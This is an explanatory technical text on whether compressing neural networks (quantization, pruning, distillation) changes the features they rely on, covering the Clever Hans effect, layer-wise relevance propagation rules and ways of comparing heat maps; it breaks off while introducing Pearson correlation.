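# Whether compression changes what a neural network relies on, and how relevance heat maps can detect it

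## Compression, prediction strategies and the Clever Hans effect

Neural network compression makes a trained network smaller, or reduces the resources needed to run it, while trying to keep its performance. A network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The results, called activations, go to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels of a large set of examples. A modern network has millions or billions of weights, normally stored in 16 or 32 bits each, and running it often takes more memory and energy than a phone or camera has available. Engineers therefore compress it, mostly by quantization (using fewer bits per number), pruning (setting weights to zero or removing whole units) or distillation (training a small network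 to imitate a large one).

Compression usually preserves a network's accuracy, but it is less clear whether the compressed network still relies on the same evidence as the original. An image classifier can recognise a boat by its hull or by the water underneath it, and if every boat in the test set is afloat, you cannot tell from accuracy which one it uses. Researchers try to detect such differences with heat maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to one output.

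### Quantization

Quantization is rounding. In the usual scheme, as Nagel, Amjad and colleagues set it out in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021), an engineer chooses a number of bits $b$, a step size $s$ and an integer offset $z$, the zero-point. A number $x$ then becomes the integer

$$q = \mathrm{clamp}\big(\mathrm{round}(x/s) + z,\; 0,\; 2^b - 1\big),$$

and wherever the network needs the number again it uses

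$$\hat{x} = s\,(q - z).$$

The clamp replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above $2^b - 1$ with $2^b - 1$, so there are $2^b$ levels, spaced $s$ apart. With four bits, a step of 0.1 and a zero-point of 8, the sixteen levels run from −0.8 to 0.7. A weight of 0.234 becomes the integer 10 and comes back as 0.2, an error of 0.034. Rounding alone never causes an error of more than half a step, here 0.05. A weight of 1.1 lies outside the range and comes back as 0.7, an error of 0.4. A bigger step would bring it into range but make every other weight coarser. Eight bits give 256 levels, which cover the same span with a step of only 0.00625, so this trade-off between range and precision mostly disappears. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts memory by a factor of four and, according to Nagel and colleagues, the computation needed for matrix multiplication by a factor of sixteen.

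In the four-bit example, a weight of 0.04 becomes exactly zero, so coarse quantization also prunes. *ECQx* (Becking, Dreyer and colleagues, 2021) treats pruning as a special form of quantization with a single level, at zero.

Post-training quantization applies the formula to a finished network, with little data or none. This is generally enough at eight bits, but at four bits and below accuracy tends to drop too far, so engineers turn to quantization-aware training, which Song, Zhao and colleagues review in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026). The network keeps its full-precision weights during training but computes its outputs with rounded copies of them, so the error it is trained to reduce includes the effect of rounding. Training uses slopes to update the weights, and a rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so no signal would get through it. The standard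 remedy, the straight-through estimator, treats rounding as if it had slope one when computing the updates, and blocks the signal only for values that the clamp has cut off. This is a coarse approximation, as the survey notes, but most methods still start from it.

The two quantization methods differ in how they can affect the evidence a network relies on. Post-training quantization perturbs a function that has already been learned. Quantization-aware training trains the network further on labelled data, including any accidental cues in that data, so the weights can reach a different solution.

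Engineers must also decide which numbers to round. The shorthand W4A16 means four-bit weights and sixteen-bit activations, while W4A4 means four bits for both. *W4A16 Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication on Decoupled Architecture* (2026) explains that rounding only the weights preserves more accuracy because it avoids the error that builds up through low-precision intermediate results. Activations are harder to round because they change with every input. In transformers, the architecture of most language models, a few tokens can have activations so large that they stretch the range and leave nearly all other values sharing a handful of levels. Becking and colleagues show that reducing the precision of activations in EfficientNet-B0, an image network, lowers its accuracy at bit widths where rounding the weights is not yet a problem. The lowest precision is a single bit, with every weight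 and activation equal to −1 or 1. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes such a network as effectively a logical circuit.

### Pruning and distillation

Pruning scores every weight or unit of a trained network and removes those that score lowest. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights, which leaves scattered zeros in the weight matrices. Structured pruning removes whole groups of weights, such as a convolutional filter, a matrix row or an entire layer. Unstructured pruning generally keeps more accuracy for the same number of weights removed, according to *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025).

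Pruning methods usually rank weights by magnitude (absolute size), over the whole network or layer by layer, and delete the smallest. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) states the assumption behind this, that small weights hardly affect the prediction. The assumption is reasonable but sometimes false, because a weight's contribution to the next layer also depends on the activation it multiplies, which varies with the data and is not part of the magnitude score. For example, a weight of 0.01 on an activation of 50 contributes more than a weight of 0.2 on an activation of 1.

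After pruning, engineers usually fine-tune the network by training the remaining weights a little longer to recover lost accuracy. (For large language models, newer methods such as SparseGPT and Wanda prune in one pass and skip this step.) *Going Beyond Classification Accuracy Metrics in Model Compression* (2020) notes that fine-tuning often restores accuracy even after heavy compression. But the usual training objective rewards only correct labels, so it would not penalize a pruned network for regaining its accuracy by relying on a different feature.

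Distillation builds a new network instead of trimming the old one. A small "student" network learns to reproduce the class probabilities of a large "teacher" network, which carry more information than bare labels. For example, if the teacher gives a photograph 70% for "horse" and 25% for "cow", the student also gets information about how the two classes resemble each other. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) reports that distillation often transfers the boundaries between classes better than training the student from scratch. Engineers combine the three procedures, for example by distilling first and then quantizing, and the order can matter.

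### What a strategy is

A network's strategy is the set of input features its output depends on and how strongly it depends on each. A feature may be a group of pixels, an outline, a texture or a word. The strength matters because few networks rely on only one feature. A boat classifier, for example, can use both the shape of the boat and the water, and compression could change how much it relies on each without eliminating either.

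Accuracy compares a network's predictions with the true labels, so it doesn't directly compare two networks. *Model Preserving Compression for Neural Networks* (2021) proposes measuring the agreement between two networks by computing accuracy with the original network's predictions in place of the true labels. The two measures can differ widely. For example, two networks that are each right on 90% of the test items disagree on 20% of them if they have no errors in common.

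Compression can change a language model's answers while leaving its accuracy almost unchanged. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compressed models of the Llama 2 and Yi families and counted "flips", answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy moved by no more than about 2%, while flips reached 13.6%. Dutta and colleagues suggest that quantization adds a little noise to the probabilities, which changes an answer most easily when the top two options were nearly tied. Near-ties are more common among wrong answers. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, one four-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the right answers on a multiple-choice exam and 13.2% of the wrong ones, and enough of those wrong answers became right to keep accuracy about level.

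*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) found the same pattern on a much larger scale, in 1,707 comparisons between a compressed language model and its baseline, collected from published evaluation records. At the median, the share of items whose correctness changed was about five times the net change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of these they still differed in which items they got right.

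A changed prediction is only weak evidence that compression changed the network's strategy. If two classes were nearly tied, a tiny perturbation can swap them while the network still weighs the same features in almost the same way. It is a worse error to treat matching predictions as proof of a shared strategy, because a network that relies on a shortcut can give the same answers as one that relies on relevant features.

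A network's strategy is also distinct from its internal computation, the steps by which it gets from input to output. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know beforehand what each layer computes. One compressed version of such a network solved its task almost perfectly, yet its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. The difference came from a single variable that the two networks encoded differently. A network can recode its intermediate results like this and still depend on its input exactly as before, so a change in its internal computation does not prove that its strategy has changed.

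### Why accuracy cannot reveal a shortcut

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, says a shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on input features that correlate with the label but are irrelevant to solving the task as intended. Its running example is a classifier that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so a network that relies on the background will do well on ordinary photographs but fail on a duck in a meadow. This correlation exists in nature, but data collection can introduce others, for example when all the waterbird pictures come from one photographer who signs them.

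Ordinary training does not prevent this. The network gets images and labels but no description of what makes a bird a waterbird, so if the background is an easier or less noisy cue, the network will tend to learn to use it.

Suppose one network classifies by the bird alone and another by the background alone, and let $q$ be the fraction of test images in which bird and background point to different labels. The two networks give the same answer on all other images, so their accuracies can differ by at most $q$. If one test image in a hundred shows a bird against a mismatched background, the gap is at most one percentage point, which compression studies routinely treat as negligible. If there are no such images, $q$ is zero and the networks agree on every test image, even though they have no feature in common. Telling them apart requires images in which bird and background point to different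 labels, or a way to see which features each network used, rather than more test data of the same kind.

### The horse and the copyright tag

This kind of failure is named after Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to understand human language and answer questions. Careful examination showed that he was reading slight changes in his questioners' faces, and he could not answer when he could not see a face. Because his answers had been correct, repeating the usual test must have made him look more capable. By analogy, a Clever Hans prediction is a correct prediction that rests on a shortcut.

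The best-known case in machine learning also involves horses. PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs labelled for twenty classes of object, and for years it was a standard benchmark. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) used it to compare a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that is not a neural network. A Fisher vector classifier summarises the local textures and edges of an image in a long list of statistics and feeds that list to a linear classifier. Overall, the neural network had a much higher mean average precision (a score for how well a classifier ranks images that contain the object above images that do not), at 72.12% against 59.99%. On horses, the neural network scored only slightly higher, at 81.60% against 80.45%.

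Bach and colleagues then drew heat maps for both using layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides an output score among the pixels. The network's map highlighted the horse, while the Fisher vector map highlighted the bottom left corner of the picture, which contained a small copyright tag.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports that about a fifth of the horse photographs carried such a tag. Nobody seems to have noticed in nearly a decade of use. The researchers edited images to check what the heat maps suggested. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. They also placed a sports car on a green meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier correctly detected no horse until they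 pasted the tag into the corner. These edits provide stronger evidence than a heat map alone because they directly test whether the classifier relies on the tag.

The tag was only part of the classifier's strategy for horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped its heat maps by similarity and found that it also relied on the horse and rider, and on hurdles and other show-ring equipment. For boats, it relied on water, and it classified a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane".

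Like the older method, the neural network relied on a shortcut. It needed square inputs, so the training procedure padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue sky, which the network learned to use as a sign of an aeroplane. Its output changed strongly when the researchers padded the images differently. Aeroplanes were its second-best class of the twenty. The researchers had missed the shortcut when they looked through heat maps for all twenty classes by eye, and found it only through the automatic grouping.

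The horse case is limited evidence about compression because the two classifiers differed in both design and training. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the network's better behaviour on horses partly to its earlier training on ImageNet, a far larger collection that includes zebras and sorrel horses. A compressed network usually starts with the original's weights and so inherits what the original learned from its earlier training, which is a reason to expect its strategy to survive. But the horse photographs do establish that if the strategy changed, the test score might not reveal it.

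### The working assumption and its critics

Practitioners still judge compressed models largely by their test scores. Engineers interviewed for *Model Compression in Practice* (2023) described the goal as a smaller model with its accuracy preserved, or with an "acceptable accuracy degradation". This goal easily leads to the assumption, which Dutta and colleagues found in the research literature, that a compressed model that keeps its benchmark accuracy is an equivalent replacement for the original. Singh audited sixteen published claims of equivalence from method papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation. None had declared in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent, and none released item-by-item results for the tasks on which it rested. Singh does not call any of the claims false. They may all be true as statements about accuracy, but they do not establish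 whether the compressed model uses the same prediction strategy as the original.

Several views dispute or qualify the assumption. One is that compression can make a network rely on different evidence, and *Going Beyond Classification Accuracy Metrics in Model Compression* shows an image on which the original and compressed networks entirely disagree about which features matter. Another, closer to the engineers' experience, is that light compression improves a network. Some engineers in *Model Compression in Practice* described "Occam's Hill", a small rise in accuracy as the smaller model has to generalise, followed by a steep fall. *Compress and Compare* (2024), citing work by Sara Hooker and others, reports that pruning an image classifier barely changes its overall accuracy but disproportionately harms performance on rare subgroups. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) finds that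 quantization can strengthen a model's reliance on spurious cues, by an amount that depends on the method and the number of bits. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) traces the degenerate heat maps of extremely sparse medical classifiers to a collapse of the gradients that Grad-CAM, a popular heat-map method, uses to compute them. A changed heat map may therefore reflect a failure of the method rather than a change of strategy.

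## How layer-wise relevance propagation assigns a prediction to pixels

Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the horse heat maps, starts from a network's output score and works backwards, dividing the score at each layer among the units that produced it until every pixel has a share. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, defined the method by constraints that the division must satisfy. Several formulas satisfy these constraints and can give quite different heat maps for the same network and image. A comparison between a compressed network and its original therefore depends on the formula as well as on the networks.

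### Dividing an output score

The method begins with an ordinary forward pass. Let $x_i$ be the activation of unit $i$ in one layer and $w_{ij}$ the weight that connects it to unit $j$ in the next. Unit $i$ contributes $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$. Unit $j$ adds up these contributions and a constant called the bias, $b_j$:

$$z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j.$$

In most image networks it then outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_j)$, which is $z_j$ if that is positive and zero otherwise.

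The next step is to choose which output to explain. A classifier computes one score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Relevance propagation normally starts from the raw score of a single class and sets the relevance of every other class to zero. Starting from the probability would mix in evidence about other classes, because a class's probability also rises when their scores fall. The chosen class is usually the predicted one, but Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, point out that starting from the true class can be more useful when the prediction is wrong.

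Suppose unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$. It sends each unit $i$ below it the message

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j,$$

so a unit that supplied a third of the sum receives a third of the relevance. Most units feed several units above them, and the relevance of unit $i$ is the total of the messages it receives:

$$R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}.$$

Repeating these two steps layer by layer, back to the input, gives each pixel value a relevance. In a colour image each pixel has three values, and the heat map usually shows the sum of their relevances.

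Without biases, the fractions $z_{ij}/z_j$ add up to one for every unit $j$, so each unit passes on exactly the relevance it received. Every layer then has the same total relevance, equal to the output score. This property, called conservation, lets us read a pixel's relevance as its share of the score. With biases it holds only approximately, because the messages from unit $j$ add up to $R_j(1 - b_j/z_j)$ and the remaining $R_j b_j/z_j$ goes to the bias.

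Under this formula, an inactive unit receives no relevance, however large its weights, and no relevance passes through a weight of zero. A contribution opposite in sign to the sum reverses the sign of the relevance passed through it. In a classifier that separates urban scenes from everything else, Samek and colleagues would expect positive relevance on buildings and negative relevance on trees. Because $z_{ij}$ contains the activation, the result applies only to the image being analyzed.

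The message formula does not include the ReLU. Bach and colleagues show that once $R_j$ is fixed, its division among the inputs does not depend on the function that turns $z_j$ into an activation, and that this function need not even be continuous. This will matter for quantized networks, where the function includes a rounding step. The method also handles pooling layers, which shrink the image between convolutions. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest activation in each small region, so that activation receives all the relevance, and average pooling is a linear layer with equal weights. Computing a heat map takes about as much computation as one backward pass in training, which makes hundreds of images per second feasible.

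### A three-input example

Take a toy horse detector with three inputs: a horse's outline $h$, fur texture $t$ and a copyright tag $c$. Each is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The network has two hidden units and one output:

$$n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.6h + 0.3t), \qquad n_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.9c), \qquad y = 1.0\,n_1 + 0.6\,n_2.$$

It answers "horse" if $y$ exceeds 0.8.

With all three inputs present, both hidden units equal 0.9 and the output is 0.9 + 0.54 = 1.44. The backward pass assigns a relevance of 0.9 to $n_1$ and 0.54 to $n_2$. It then splits the 0.9 in proportion to the contributions of the two inputs to $n_1$, giving 0.6 to the outline and 0.3 to the texture. The tag is the only input to $n_2$, so it receives all 0.54, which is 37.5% of the output.

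We can compress the network in two ways. Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest of the five weights, the 0.3 on fur texture. Coarse quantization rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of 0.5, so 0.6 and 0.3 both become 0.5, 0.9 becomes 1.0, and 1.0 does not change.

| | Original | Pruned | Rounded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output with all inputs present | 1.44 | 1.14 | 1.50 |
| Relevance of outline | 0.60 (41.7%) | 0.60 (52.6%) | 0.50 (33.3%) |
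| Relevance of texture | 0.30 (20.8%) | 0 | 0.50 (33.3%) |
| Relevance of tag | 0.54 (37.5%) | 0.54 (47.4%) | 0.50 (33.3%) |
| Output without the tag | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Answer without the tag | horse | not horse | horse |

All three networks classify the full picture as a horse, so they would have the same accuracy on a test set of such pictures, even though only the pruned network now needs the tag.

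Pruning did not change any weight connected to the tag, and the tag's relevance stayed at 0.54. Its share rose because the network lost some of its other evidence. Rounding the weights raised texture's share by 12.5 percentage points, more than the tag gained from pruning, yet the rounded network's decision is further from depending on the tag than the original's was. The size of a change in a heat map is therefore a poor guide to how much the change matters, and it helps to know which feature gained and whether the decision would stay the same without that feature.

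A feature can also have a large share of the relevance without being necessary. If the threshold were 0.5 instead of 0.8, the relevances would be the same, but the pruned network would still recognise the horse without the tag.

In this example, subtracting the tag's relevance from the output correctly predicts the output without the tag: 1.44 − 0.54 = 0.90. This works because there are no biases and the two hidden units stay in the linear part of the ReLU. Subtraction fails for a unit such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(2c - h)$. With both inputs present, its output is 1 and the tag's relevance is 2. Removing the tag lowers the output by only 1, because the ReLU's output cannot go below zero.

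### Why there are several rules

The basic rule produces very large relevance values when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a unit receives contributions of 1.0 and −0.9, which add up to 0.1, and has a relevance of 1 to pass on. The rule assigns 10 to the first input and −9 to the second. These values still add up to 1, but each is much larger in magnitude than the relevance being passed on, and they grow without limit as the sum of the contributions approaches zero.

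The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j.$$

This keeps the messages bounded, but the constant absorbs some relevance, so relevance is no longer conserved. The constant absorbs the most from units whose inputs are weak or contradictory, which also removes noise.

The gamma rule instead gives extra weight to positive contributions. Writing $w^+$ for a weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and leaving out biases,

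$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_k x_k\,(w_{kj} + \gamma w_{kj}^+)}\, R_j.$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is the basic rule, and as $\gamma$ grows the negative contributions matter less and less.

The alpha-beta rule divides relevance among the positive contributions and the negative contributions separately and then combines the results:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = (1 + \beta)\,R_j\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+} \;-\; \beta\,R_j\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_k z_{kj}^-}.$$

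The factor $1 + \beta$ is called $\alpha$. Here $z_{ij}^+$ is the contribution of unit $i$ if that is positive and zero otherwise, and $z_{ij}^-$ is the contribution if it is negative and zero otherwise. (Bach and colleagues write the rule with a plus sign and a negative $\beta$, which comes to the same thing.) With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ the rule ignores negative contributions completely. The unit with contributions of 1.0 and −0.9 shows how much the rules differ:

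| Rule | Message to the 1.0 input | Message to the −0.9 input | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 10 | −9 | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.1 | 5 | −4.5 | 0.5 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.82 | −0.82 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Early applications used one rule in every layer. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes the problems this causes. In a ReLU network, using the basic rule throughout gives the same map as multiplying each pixel by the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to that pixel. In deep networks the gradient becomes noisy, an effect known as gradient shattering, which makes the heat map speckled. The alpha-beta rule gives much cleaner maps, but they hardly depend on the class. For a photograph of a cat and a Bernese mountain dog, the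 maps for "cat" and "dog" mark nearly the same areas.

The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(h + c) - \mathrm{ReLU}(c)$, where $h$ is the outline and $c$ is the tag, shows why the second failure is serious for anyone looking for shortcuts. For inputs of 0 or 1 its output always equals $h$, so the tag has no effect on it. With both inputs present, the hidden units are 2 and 1. If we use the alpha-beta rule with $\beta = 0$ in both layers, the unit with the negative output weight gets no relevance, and the tag receives half of the total. This violates the dummy axiom listed in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), under which an input without any effect should get a score of zero. If we use the basic rule at the output and the alpha-beta rule below it, the hidden units get relevances of 2 and −1, the two messages to the tag cancel, and the outline gets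 all the relevance.

Practitioners now generally use a composite of rules, with the epsilon or basic rule in the fully connected layers near the output, where opposing evidence for different classes comes together, and the gamma or alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers below, where noise is the bigger problem. The input layer needs its own rule because pixel values, unlike ReLU activations, can be negative after preprocessing. One option, the flat rule, spreads each unit's relevance evenly over all its inputs, which gives a coarser but steadier map. Becking and colleagues use $\beta = 1$ in the convolutional layers, because with $\beta = 0$ parts of the network that contributed only negatively might receive no relevance.

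Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested the composite on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and about 10,000 PASCAL VOC photographs. They measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside a box drawn around the object, and the composite located objects better than a single rule did. This is evidence that the composite's heat maps are more accurate only if the networks rely on the objects. To check that they do, the researchers covered either the object or the background with average colours, and the class score dropped more when they covered the object. This reasonably supports the assumption on average, but a correct heat map of a network that relies on a watermark would score badly on the box test.

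Samek and colleagues also justify most of the rules theoretically by deriving them from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point by a straight line. Near the image, they treat the relevance of unit $j$ as its activation times a constant. The expansion then gives input $i$ an amount of relevance proportional to $(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)\,w_{ij}$, where $\tilde{x}$ is the reference point. Placing $\tilde{x}$ at zero gives the basic rule. Moving it slightly towards the actual activations gives the epsilon rule, and the gamma rule corresponds to a point where the ReLU is just about to switch off. The reference points for epsilon and gamma lie closer to the real data, and Samek and colleagues say this is why those rules produce cleaner maps.

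The derivation doesn't fix the values of $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes the need to adjust them for each dataset as the main weakness of these rules. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues tried six values of $\gamma$ in each of four groups of layers of VGG-13, an older convolutional network. The best setting depended on the measure of heat-map quality, although a high $\gamma$ in the layers nearest the pixels did well on faithfulness, localisation and simplicity. If someone tuned the rules separately for an original network and its compressed version, some of the difference between the heat maps would come from the tuning.

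### Running the method on a compressed network

Layer-wise relevance propagation works the same way on a pruned network as on an unpruned one, but applying it to a quantized network takes more care. In a pruned network, weights of zero carry no relevance, and the heat map still has one value per pixel even if pruning has removed whole units.

The calculation must use the dequantized weights $\hat{x}$, which the network recovers from the stored integers, rather than the integers themselves. In the earlier four-bit example, the integer 8 stands for a weight of zero. If the software computed contributions from the integers, a connection with no effect would look like one of the stronger ones.

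If the network also rounds its activations, relevance passes backward through the rounding steps unchanged, as it does through a ReLU. The message formula doesn't involve the slope of the activation function, so in principle this needs no approximation. But most software computes relevance as a modified gradient, which a rounding step would block. Becking and colleagues therefore run both the forward and backward passes through the quantized network with the straight-through estimator, which treats rounding as the identity when computing gradients. They collect the relevance of each weight as well as each input, to decide which weights to keep. The estimator usually sets the gradient to zero for clamped values, which would erase the relevance of the largest activations in a heat map, so a comparison should let relevance through there too.

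Batch normalisation can distort a comparison even more. These layers rescale the sums in a network using averages collected during training. In a finished network they only multiply and add constants, so one can fold them into the neighbouring layer. If a layer with weight $w$ and bias $b$ is followed by batch normalisation with mean $\mu$, variance $v$, scale $g$, shift $a$ and a small constant $\delta$, the folded layer has

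$$w' = \frac{g\,w}{\sqrt{v + \delta}}, \qquad b' = \frac{g\,(b - \mu)}{\sqrt{v + \delta}} + a.$$

Folding leaves the function unchanged but may change the heat map. If $g$ is negative, an input with a positive weight lowers the result. A rule that favours positive contributions would favour this input before folding but not after.

Pahde and colleagues found that, on ImageNet photographs and with a set of rules based on $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, folding batch normalisation raised the share of relevance inside the object's box from 0.65 to 0.77 for VGG-16 and from 0.68 to 0.81 for DenseNet-121. For EfficientNet-B0, the share fell from 0.79 to 0.73 and the map became less faithful. Folding did not change any of these networks' outputs for any image. Software that prepares networks for deployment often folds batch normalisation before quantizing, so if a researcher leaves the original network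 unfolded, folding alone can make its heat map differ from the quantized network's.

ResNets, a common family of image networks, have skip connections, which carry a layer's input around a block of layers and add it to the block's output. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (Otsuki, Iida and colleagues, 2024) divides the relevance between the two routes in proportion to the absolute values they contributed. If the skip connection supplied 3 and the block supplied 1, the skip connection gets three quarters of the relevance. The method passes relevance through batch normalisation unchanged instead of folding the normalisation into a neighbouring layer, so its maps are not directly comparable with maps from folded networks. It also rounds the finished heat map to eight levels to spread the relevance more evenly. The rounding may help a viewer, but it could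 hide a small difference between two networks.

Both networks need the same propagation rules, the same treatment of special layers and the same output class. Using the same class matters when compression has changed the prediction. If the original network predicts "horse" and the compressed one predicts "cow", starting each map from its own network's prediction would compare evidence for a horse with evidence for a cow.

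The same settings can affect two networks differently. Setting $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in both layers of the toy detector leaves the tag's share at 37.5% in the original network but raises it from 47.4% to 48.6% in the pruned one. The pruned network's first hidden unit has a smaller sum, so the same constant absorbs a larger part of its relevance. The effect is small here, but it is a reason to repeat a comparison with a second value of $\varepsilon$.

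One broader objection to using relevance propagation for this purpose is that it violates implementation invariance, as the folding results show. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) argues for this requirement, under which two networks with equal outputs for all inputs always get the same attributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) allows an exception for the standard rules on particular families of architecture. The violation can cause a false alarm when heat maps are compared, because compression may reroute a computation inside the network and change the heat map while the output depends on the input exactly as before.

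The opposite objection is that the method may hardly react to changes in a network's weights, and so could miss the effects of compression. *Sparse Explanations of Neural Networks Using Pruned Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Yanez Sarmiento, Witzke and colleagues, 2024) cites two earlier studies that found this, one by Adebayo and others and one by Sixt and others. A later study by Arras and others did not confirm the finding, and attributed the earlier results partly to maps that did not distinguish between classes. This fits how the alpha-beta rule behaves when it is used in every layer, and is another reason to use a composite.

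### Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and LIME

Most studies that compare compressed networks with their originals use one of three other methods. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced one of these, Grad-CAM, which uses only the last convolutional layer. This layer consists of many small maps, each showing where in the image one learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each map to get its weight, adds up the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. In user studies, a version that combined these maps with a finer-grained method helped untrained people pick the stronger of two networks even when both made identical predictions, which is close to what a compression study needs. But the map is coarse. For VGG-16 it has 14 × 14 cells, each covering 16 × 16 pixels of the input, so a small copyright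 tag may blur into its surroundings. Setting negative values to zero also removes evidence against the class. Otsuki and colleagues note that relying on the last convolutional layer can obscure what earlier layers contribute. Applied to the hidden units of the toy detector, Grad-CAM would show the contribution of $n_1$ falling from 0.9 to 0.6 after pruning, but not whether the network had lost the outline or the texture.

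Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, compares the image $x$ with a baseline $x'$, usually a black image. It moves from the baseline to the image in a straight line and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + u\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,du.$$

In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough. The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. They depend only on the function, not on how the network computes it, so folding batch normalisation leaves them unchanged. Because each score includes the factor $x_i - x'_i$, a pixel that equals the baseline always scores zero. With a black baseline, the method therefore cannot mark black lettering, even if the network relies on it. It can also give no credit to a necessary input. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, all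 the credit goes to $x_1$, although the output would be 0 without $x_2$. If activations are rounded, researchers have to replace the true gradient with a straight-through gradient, and the scores are no longer guaranteed to add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

LIME needs no gradients or access to the network's internals, so it can run on the quantized model exactly as deployed. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into patches of similar pixels called superpixels, grey out random sets of them and record the class score each time. They then fit a linear model that predicts the score from which patches are visible, giving more weight to versions close to the original image, and its coefficients become the heat map. Applied to a text classifier with 94% accuracy, the same procedure revealed that the model was distinguishing atheist from Christian newsgroup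 posts by words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. With images, the result depends heavily on the patches. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) explains that LIME can score only the regions defined by the segmentation, so a tag that shares a patch with some grass cannot get its own score. According to *LIMEcraft* (2021), image noise can change the patches considerably. LIME also cannot detect features that belong to no patch, such as the sepia tone in Ribeiro and colleagues' example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The greyed-out images look unlike ordinary photographs, as *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) points out, so a compressed network may react to them differently even if it treats real images the same way. The default settings listed in the same paper, 50 patches and 1,000 random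 samples, cover only a tiny fraction of the $2^{50}$ possible combinations, so two runs on the same network can disagree. Using the same patches and random samples for both networks removes this source of difference from the comparison.

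## How the explanations of two networks are compared

Researchers compare a compressed network with its original by reducing hundreds of pairs of heat maps to a few numbers. Stability measures compare the two networks' maps of the same image. Localisation measures compare each map with a hand-drawn outline of the object in the image. Faithfulness measures alter the image to test whether each map matches its own network's behaviour. The results can disagree. For example, two networks can produce very different maps of a horse that both fall inside its outline.

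### Similarity between two maps

Let $a_p$ and $b_p$ be the values of pixel $p$ in the original network's map and in the compressed network's map. Cosine similarity treats each map as a long vector and measures the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_p a_p b_p}{\sqrt{\sum_p a_p^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_p b_p^2}}.$$

The cosine similarity of two maps equals 1 if one is a positive multiple of the other, so it does not depend on their overall strength. It is misleadingly high for maps without negative values, such as Grad-CAM maps. Two maps filled with unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, because the average product of two such numbers is 1/4 and the average square of one is 1/3.

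Pearson correlation avoids this by first subtracting each map's mean, $\bar a$ or $\bar b$:

$$r(a,b) = \frac{\sum_p (a_p - \bar a)(b_p - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_p (a_p - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_p (b_p - \bar b)^2}}.$$

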